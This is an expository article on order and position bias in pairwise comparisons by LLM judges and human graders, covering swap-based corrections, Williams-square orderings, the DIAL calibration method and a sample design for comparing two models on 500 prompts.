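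A small position bias could also break a tie that close. Suppose a top model has 5,000 votes, the site assigns sides at random, and $g$ is 0.13. By chance, the model will appear slightly more often in one slot than in the other, which typically moves its score by about a third of an Elo point. By a rough calculation, removing two losses to much weaker models would move it by about the same amount. Both shifts are much smaller than the ordinary sampling error of more than five points. A systematic imbalance would matter more. If the model appeared second in 55% of its comparisons, it would gain 2.3 points, and more votes would not remove that gain.

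### Do reversals between close rivals matter?

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that researchers worry too much about inconsistency figures. Most reversals happen when two items are close in quality, where even a good judge's choice is nearly random. These errors go in both directions and tend to cancel out. When one item is clearly better, errors nearly always favor the weaker one, so they accumulate and compress the whole scale.

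In one simulation, every judge agreed with the human verdict in exactly 60% of comparisons, and the judges differed only in which comparisons they got wrong. The rankings became less accurate as more of the errors fell on pairs that were far apart.

They then had six language models compare 200 texts from each of two collections, one of school reading passages and one of student essays. The table shows the results for four of the models on the reading passages. "Close" and "far" are the quarters of the pairs with the smallest and largest gaps in human ratings. The last column is the correlation between the model's ranking and the human one.

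| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma 3 4B changed its choice in 78% of pairs when the order was swapped, and nearly all these reversals favoured the first slot. Its lean was therefore about as strong as in the example with a $g$ of 2, but in the opposite direction. Even so, it ranked the passages almost as well as GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent in 78% of pairs. We would expect this from compression, because when each pair is judged in both orders, a strong lean shrinks the gaps between texts but preserves much of their ranking.

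Across all six judges and both collections, consistency on far pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy, compared with 0.25 for close pairs and 0.56 for all pairs together. Only the far-pair correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But the analysis has just twelve data points, two from each judge, and a correlation of 0.56 is not negligible. These results are evidence that far pairs are more informative, but they don't show that overall consistency is useless for choosing a judge.

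In each of the two votes that were enough to change the winner, a leading GPT-4 version lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. These were errors on lopsided pairs, the kind that Brocai and Becker consider most harmful. This partly explains how leaderboards can be so fragile even if reversals between close rivals do little harm.

The two studies also measure success differently. Brocai and Becker measure how well a judge recovers a whole ranking, whereas Huang and colleagues look at which model comes first. Swapping the top two of six models, as happened on MT-Bench, lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. Swapping the top two of 200 texts lowers it by less than 0.00001, so a judge can score almost perfectly on a long list and still pick the wrong winner.

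A reversed verdict between two close rivals rarely disturbs the rest of the list, but it has a large effect on the gap between them. When every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same as the ranking by total wins. Reversing one verdict between the top two changes the gap by two wins, because one loses a win and the other gains it. Reversing a verdict between one of them and a distant opponent changes the gap by only one.

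Both claims can therefore be true, and which one matters depends on what the ranking is for. Brocai and Becker say that close pairs will matter more on leaderboards of similar models. A judge like Gemma 3 4B may be good enough to sort 200 texts from easy to hard. But if two leading models are 10 Elo points apart, the better one should win only 51.4% of the time, and an unbiased judge needs about 4,800 comparisons to put that lead two standard errors from zero. A judge with a $g$ of 2 needs about 11,500, even with perfectly balanced orders.

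## Orders, repeats and corrections that reduce the effect

Telling a judge to ignore order doesn't seem to help much. Early LLM judges favoured one slot despite such instructions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight judges that scored a text by choosing from a list of described scores. The judges tended to favour certain positions on the list, and telling them to ignore the order weakened this preference by only 1%. Asking them to check each option step by step weakened it by 8%. Giving them two worked examples, one from each end of the scale, weakened it by about a third, but significant bias remained in 11 of 12 tests.

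The more reliable remedies change the order itself or correct for it afterwards.

### A different order for every judge

At Eurovision, all the jurors and viewers get the songs in the same order, so averaging their scores doesn't reduce the error that the order causes. Suppose the last of sixteen slots adds 0.6 points more than the first, with even steps in between. An entrant's slot then typically moves its average score up or down by 0.18 points, even with a thousand judges. If each judge gets a separate random order, the slot effects partly cancel, and the typical error in the average falls to 0.06 points with ten judges and 0.02 with a hundred.

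Antipov and Pokryshevskaya propose a partial version for Eurovision, which would reverse the running order for the juries. This is possible because the juries vote on a dress rehearsal and the public votes on the live show. They compare their proposal to surveys that show each respondent the answer options in a different order.

By their estimates, when juries and viewers hear the songs in the same order, the closing song gains about 4.1 places over the opening song in a 25-song final, averaged over the two rankings. If juries heard the songs in reverse order, the two effects would mostly cancel, leaving a gap of less than one place. But the estimate for juries is very uncertain. If order doesn't affect juries, reversing it for them would change nothing, and the viewers' bias would remain.

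Reversing the order also can't remove an advantage shared by songs at both ends of the show, such as the one Haan and colleagues found in older Eurovision results. A song that opened for the juries would close for the public, so in a field of twenty it would keep an advantage of about 1.2 places over a song in the middle. The rehearsal would also no longer follow the real sequence of stage changes.

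Graders of AI outputs don't have these problems, because software can easily shuffle the queue for each person. Shuffling stops a warm-up period or a change in standards from consistently favouring one model, though it doesn't make any single verdict more accurate.

Software can also put each model first equally often. If a coin toss decides which of two models appears first on each of 500 prompts, the number of times a given model appears first will typically differ from the expected 250 by about 11. An exact split takes no more effort and removes that imbalance.

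### Judging each pair in both orders

Judging each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped the second time, puts each response in both positions. This doubles the number of verdicts, and the tester has to decide what to do when the two verdicts on a pair disagree.

Swap-and-average scores a response in both orders, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and takes the mean. Swap-and-tie keeps a verdict only if it is the same in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) uses swap-and-tie to score student essays with LLM judges.

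| Verdicts in the two orders | Average for X | Swap-and-tie for X |
|---|---|---|
| X wins both | 1 | 1 |
| X wins one, the other is a tie | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| X wins one, Y wins one | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both are ties | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y wins one, the other is a tie | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Y wins both | 0 | 0 |

Averaging and swap-and-tie give identical scores if the judge has to pick a winner. They differ when the judge can declare a tie, which matters most for close pairs. Suppose X is slightly better than Y. When X comes first, it wins 60% of the time, ties 20% and loses 20%. When X comes second, it wins 30%, ties 20% and loses 50%. Averaging gives X an expected score of 0.55. Swap-and-tie gives it 0.54, because it counts a win in one order and a tie in the other as a tie.

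Swap-and-tie can discard more information when judges rate how much better one response is. If X leads by two points from the first slot and trails by one from the second, averaging puts X half a point ahead, but swap-and-tie records a tie. That half point could be noise for one pair, but over hundreds of pairs such leads add up to useful evidence. Swap-and-tie is better suited to decisions about individual pairs, such as when a developer wants to train a model only on clear preferences.

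Neither method undoes the compression of win rates under a strongly biased judge, and dropping the ties overcorrects for it.

An LLM judge can see the reversed pair in a fresh prompt, but a person may remember the first showing. Studies that swap the order for human graders therefore need either different people for the two orders or a delay long enough for the grader to forget. The length of the delay is hard to choose, since someone may remember a striking answer for weeks. If the study uses different people, it also needs some pairs that several people judge in the same order, to separate order effects from ordinary differences of opinion.

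If prompts are plentiful, judging 1,000 prompts once each, half in each order, will usually give a more precise win rate between two models than judging 500 prompts in both orders. A good response tends to win from both slots, so the second verdict partly repeats the first. Judging in both orders is worthwhile when prompts are scarce, when individual verdicts matter, or when the tester wants to measure the bias.

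### Four orders for four responses

When judges see more than two responses, a simple reversal isn't enough. Four responses have 24 possible orders, but a Williams square, a design by the statistician E. J. Williams, needs only four of them:

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

To build it, a researcher numbers responses A to D from 0 to 3 and writes the first order as 0, 1, 3, 2. Each later order adds 1 to every number in the previous one, with 3 going back to 0. Each response then appears once in each position and comes directly after each of the others exactly once. For example, B follows A in order 1, D in order 3 and C in order 4.

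Simple rotation (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) also puts each response in each position once, but B comes directly after A in three of the four orders and never directly after C or D. If a strong response makes the next one look worse, rotation puts B at a disadvantage whenever A is strong.

The Williams square still leaves a small distortion. No response follows itself, so the best response always follows weaker ones and the worst always follows stronger ones. If each score pulls the next towards it as strongly as in the face-rating experiment, the gaps between the responses' scores shrink by about 5%, but their ranking doesn't change. The design also doesn't balance which response appeared two places earlier.

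Four orders require four LLM calls, or a number of human graders divisible by four. Balancing three responses takes all six possible orders, and balancing five takes ten. With many graders and long lists, giving each person a separate random order is simpler and achieves nearly the same balance.

### Correcting with a statistical model

Some existing data were collected using unbalanced presentation orders, and a statistical correction may be the only way to fix them. DIAL, which Cai and colleagues published in September 2026, combines many LLM judgments with a small number of human ones.

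The method first fits a Bradley-Terry model with an order term to each judge's verdicts. This produces, for each judge $k$, scores $s_k$ for the models and an estimate of the judge's lean towards the first or second slot. Later steps use only the scores and discard the estimated lean. Using scores also avoids the compression that comes from averaging verdicts.

Next, DIAL looks for what the judges have in common. It writes their scores as

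$$s_k=\gamma_k\,\mu+\text{disagreement}_k,$$

where $\mu$ is a consensus set of scores and $\gamma_k$ shows how strongly judge $k$ follows it. The remaining term captures systematic ways in which the judges differ.

The human verdicts then adjust the consensus to human preferences. In the simplest version, the human scores are $c\,\mu$, where only $c$ is unknown. A few verdicts can be enough to estimate it, whereas twenty models would normally require 19 separate estimates from the human data. However, $c$ can only stretch or shrink the gaps between models, not change their order, unless it is negative and reverses the whole list. If all the LLM judges share a mistaken preference for one model, this version keeps the mistake.

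An adaptive version lets the human verdicts change the consensus too. It chooses the scores that minimise

$$\text{human error}+\lambda\times\text{LLM error},$$

where each error measures how badly the scores fit that set of verdicts. A large $\lambda$ keeps the result close to the LLM consensus, and $\lambda=0$ uses only the human data. DIAL chooses the weight by estimating how well each candidate would predict a human verdict left out of the fit.

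Cai and colleagues tested the method in simulations with ten models and four LLM judges, in which one response in each pair appeared first 75% of the time. With at most 200 human comparisons, the ranking from human data alone had a Kendall correlation of 0.75 with the true ranking (1 means an identical order). Adding the LLM verdicts through the simplest version of DIAL raised this to 0.98, but this simulation made human preferences identical to the LLM consensus, the most favourable case. When human preferences also depended on something the judges disagreed about, the adaptive version that used only the consensus reached 0.83 to 0.94, while one that included the disagreement term reached 0.93 to 0.97.

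DIAL also assumes that a judge's lean is the same for every pair. When the researchers let the lean vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the correlation for the adaptive version fell from 0.97 to 0.93. That was still higher than the 0.89 from 800 human comparisons alone.

To test this on real data, they collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks, with every pair shown in both orders. They took the five judges that changed their verdicts most often and kept all the verdicts from one order but only 5% from the other. A method that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while DIAL remained stable, even when they added eight artificial judges that chose the first response 90% of the time.

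This is good evidence that an order term can correct lopsided data, but weaker evidence for using DIAL when the tester can choose the orders, since balancing them would prevent most of the damage. The human calibration step is also not unique to DIAL. On Chatbot Arena, a rival method that started from the same position-corrected consensus stayed within 0.013 of DIAL's correlation with the human ranking.

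DIAL leaves out ties and doesn't include an order term for the human verdicts, so any human position bias counts as a real preference. This may not matter much on Arena. In the sample that Cai and colleagues used, 51.0% of the 5,430 decided votes went to the response labelled "a", which is about 1.5 standard errors from an even split. If that label marks the left-hand response, voters didn't clearly favour either side.

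### Why correction often gains little

Shibata and Miyamura compared essay scores with and without swap-and-tie. Five LLMs judged 5,000 randomly chosen pairs for each essay topic, and a small neural network turned the verdicts into scores. The table shows how well these scores agreed with human grades on ASAP (school essays) and TOEFL11 (essays by learners of English). The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

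| Judge | Essays | Swap inconsistency | Agreement without correction | Agreement with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | ASAP | 42.8% | 0.611 | 0.617 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ASAP | 28.8% | 0.630 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASAP | 21.6% | 0.661 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o mini | ASAP | 13.8% | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| GPT-4o | ASAP | 10.4% | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Mistral 7B | TOEFL11 | 51.4% | 0.510 | 0.536 |
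| Llama 3.2 3B | TOEFL11 | 39.0% | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TOEFL11 | 23.8% | 0.628 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4o mini | TOEFL11 | 10.5% | 0.664 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | TOEFL11 | 17.0% | 0.648 | 0.645 |

Agreement rose by 0.006 on average but fell slightly in three of the ten cases. Judges that changed their verdicts more often when the order was swapped tended to gain more (correlation 0.83). Only the two largest gains, 0.026 and 0.020, look big enough to matter.

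The gains were probably small because the researchers drew the pairs at random in either order. Each essay therefore appeared first about as often as second, which already gave the uncorrected scores some protection against order effects. Correction also doubled the number of LLM calls. Agreement generally improved with more comparisons, so using the extra calls to compare new pairs might have helped as much as repeating old ones in reverse.

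Xu and colleagues compared three ways of ordering the score descriptions in a rubric, giving each the same number of judgments. With a five-point scale, they used ten balanced orders, ten random orders, or the usual order ten times. The judges scored stories and news summaries that people had also rated, in twelve combinations of judge and material.

Balanced orders gave detectably better agreement with the human ratings than the usual order in eight of the twelve combinations, and never detectably worse. The largest gain in correlation was 0.083. Random orders did almost as well, with differences of at most 0.015. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%.

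The detailed results only loosely support the researchers' conclusion that changing the order improves agreement with people mainly for strongly biased judges. GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, gained a detectable 0.018 on the summaries, while Gemma 3 12B, the second most biased, gained nothing on the stories. Across the six judges, the correlation between bias strength and average gain is only about 0.3.

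Some of the gain may also come from averaging different judgments rather than from removing bias. The judges ran at a setting that made their answers nearly deterministic, so ten repeats in the usual order gave little more information than one. Ten different orders produced more varied judgments to average.

Overall agreement can change little even when many individual results change. When Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to the same prompt, switching from the usual order to balanced orders changed the top response for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may be broken ties, because several responses often get the same whole-number score. But these changes matter more than the average correlation for anyone who uses a judge to pick the best response to each prompt.

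The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a judge scored several qualities in one reply, moving a criterion changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Shuffling the criteria is therefore worthwhile even with only one response to judge.

Correction can also make rankings worse, as Wang and Pananjady's method for scores given one at a time did when the orders were already balanced. It therefore makes sense to balance the orders first, measure the remaining bias, and correct only if that bias is large enough to affect the decision.

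### A plan for comparing two models on 500 prompts

Suppose a company wants ten human graders to compare models P and Q on 500 prompts. Two graders judge each prompt, one seeing P's output first and the other seeing Q's first, for 1,000 verdicts.

The prompts are divided into ten blocks of 50. Grader 1 judges blocks 1 and 2, grader 2 judges blocks 2 and 3, and so on until grader 10, who judges blocks 10 and 1. Within each block, one grader sees P first on 25 prompts and Q first on the other 25, and the other grader sees the reverse. Each grader therefore judges 100 prompts, with P first on exactly 50, and never sees the same pair twice. Software hides the models' names and shuffles each grader's queue.

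**Practice.** All ten graders begin with the same ten practice pairs, which include clear wins, close calls and pairs of poor responses. The company discards their verdicts on these pairs. According to calibration theory, practice should let graders learn the range of responses before their verdicts count, but it may not fully remove the warm-up effect.

**Repeated items.** All ten graders also judge the same twelve extra pairs, six near the start and six near the end. Which six come first varies by grader, so every pair appears early for some and late for others. The slots vary in the same way. Because the early and late verdicts on a pair come from different people, memory can't affect the comparison.

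For each pair, the graders choose the better response and say whether it is good enough to use, since a change in standards may show up only in the second answer. The twelve repeated pairs give only 60 early and 60 late answers, too few to reliably detect anything but a large shift. Because the main queue is shuffled, the company can check more precisely by comparing the 500 answers from the first halves of the queues with the 500 from the second halves.

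The repeated pairs also show how often people disagree when they see the same order, for comparison with their disagreement in opposite orders.

Each grader makes 122 comparisons, which takes about eight hours at four minutes each. Practice and repeated items account for 18% of the work.

**Figures to publish.** The results below are invented to show what the company should report.

| Figure | Example |
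|---|---|
| P's wins when first | 290 of 500 (58%) |
| P's wins when second | 260 of 500 (52%) |
| P's win rate over both orders | 55%, standard error 1.7 points |
| Verdicts for the first slot | 530 of 1,000 (53%), standard error 1.4 points |
| Both graders chose P | 180 prompts |
| Both graders chose Q | 130 prompts |
| First slot won both times | 110 prompts |
| Second slot won both times | 80 prompts |
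| Disagreement in opposite orders | 38% |
| Disagreement in the same order, repeated pairs | 36% |
| Winning response good enough, first half of queue | 84% |
| Winning response good enough, second half of queue | 79% |

P won 55% of the verdicts, almost three standard errors above an even split. The graders slightly favoured the first slot, by about two standard errors. P won 58% of the verdicts when it appeared first and 52% when it appeared second, so always showing it first would have exaggerated its lead, and always showing it second would have made the two models look tied. Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences of opinion, since graders who saw the same order disagreed almost as often. The graders may also have become stricter as they went on, but this would have affected both models equally.

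The standard errors account for the sampling of prompts but not for the choice of the ten graders, so a different group of graders could give a somewhat different result. The company should also release each verdict with its grader, slot and place in the queue, so others can check the position figures or fit an order term.
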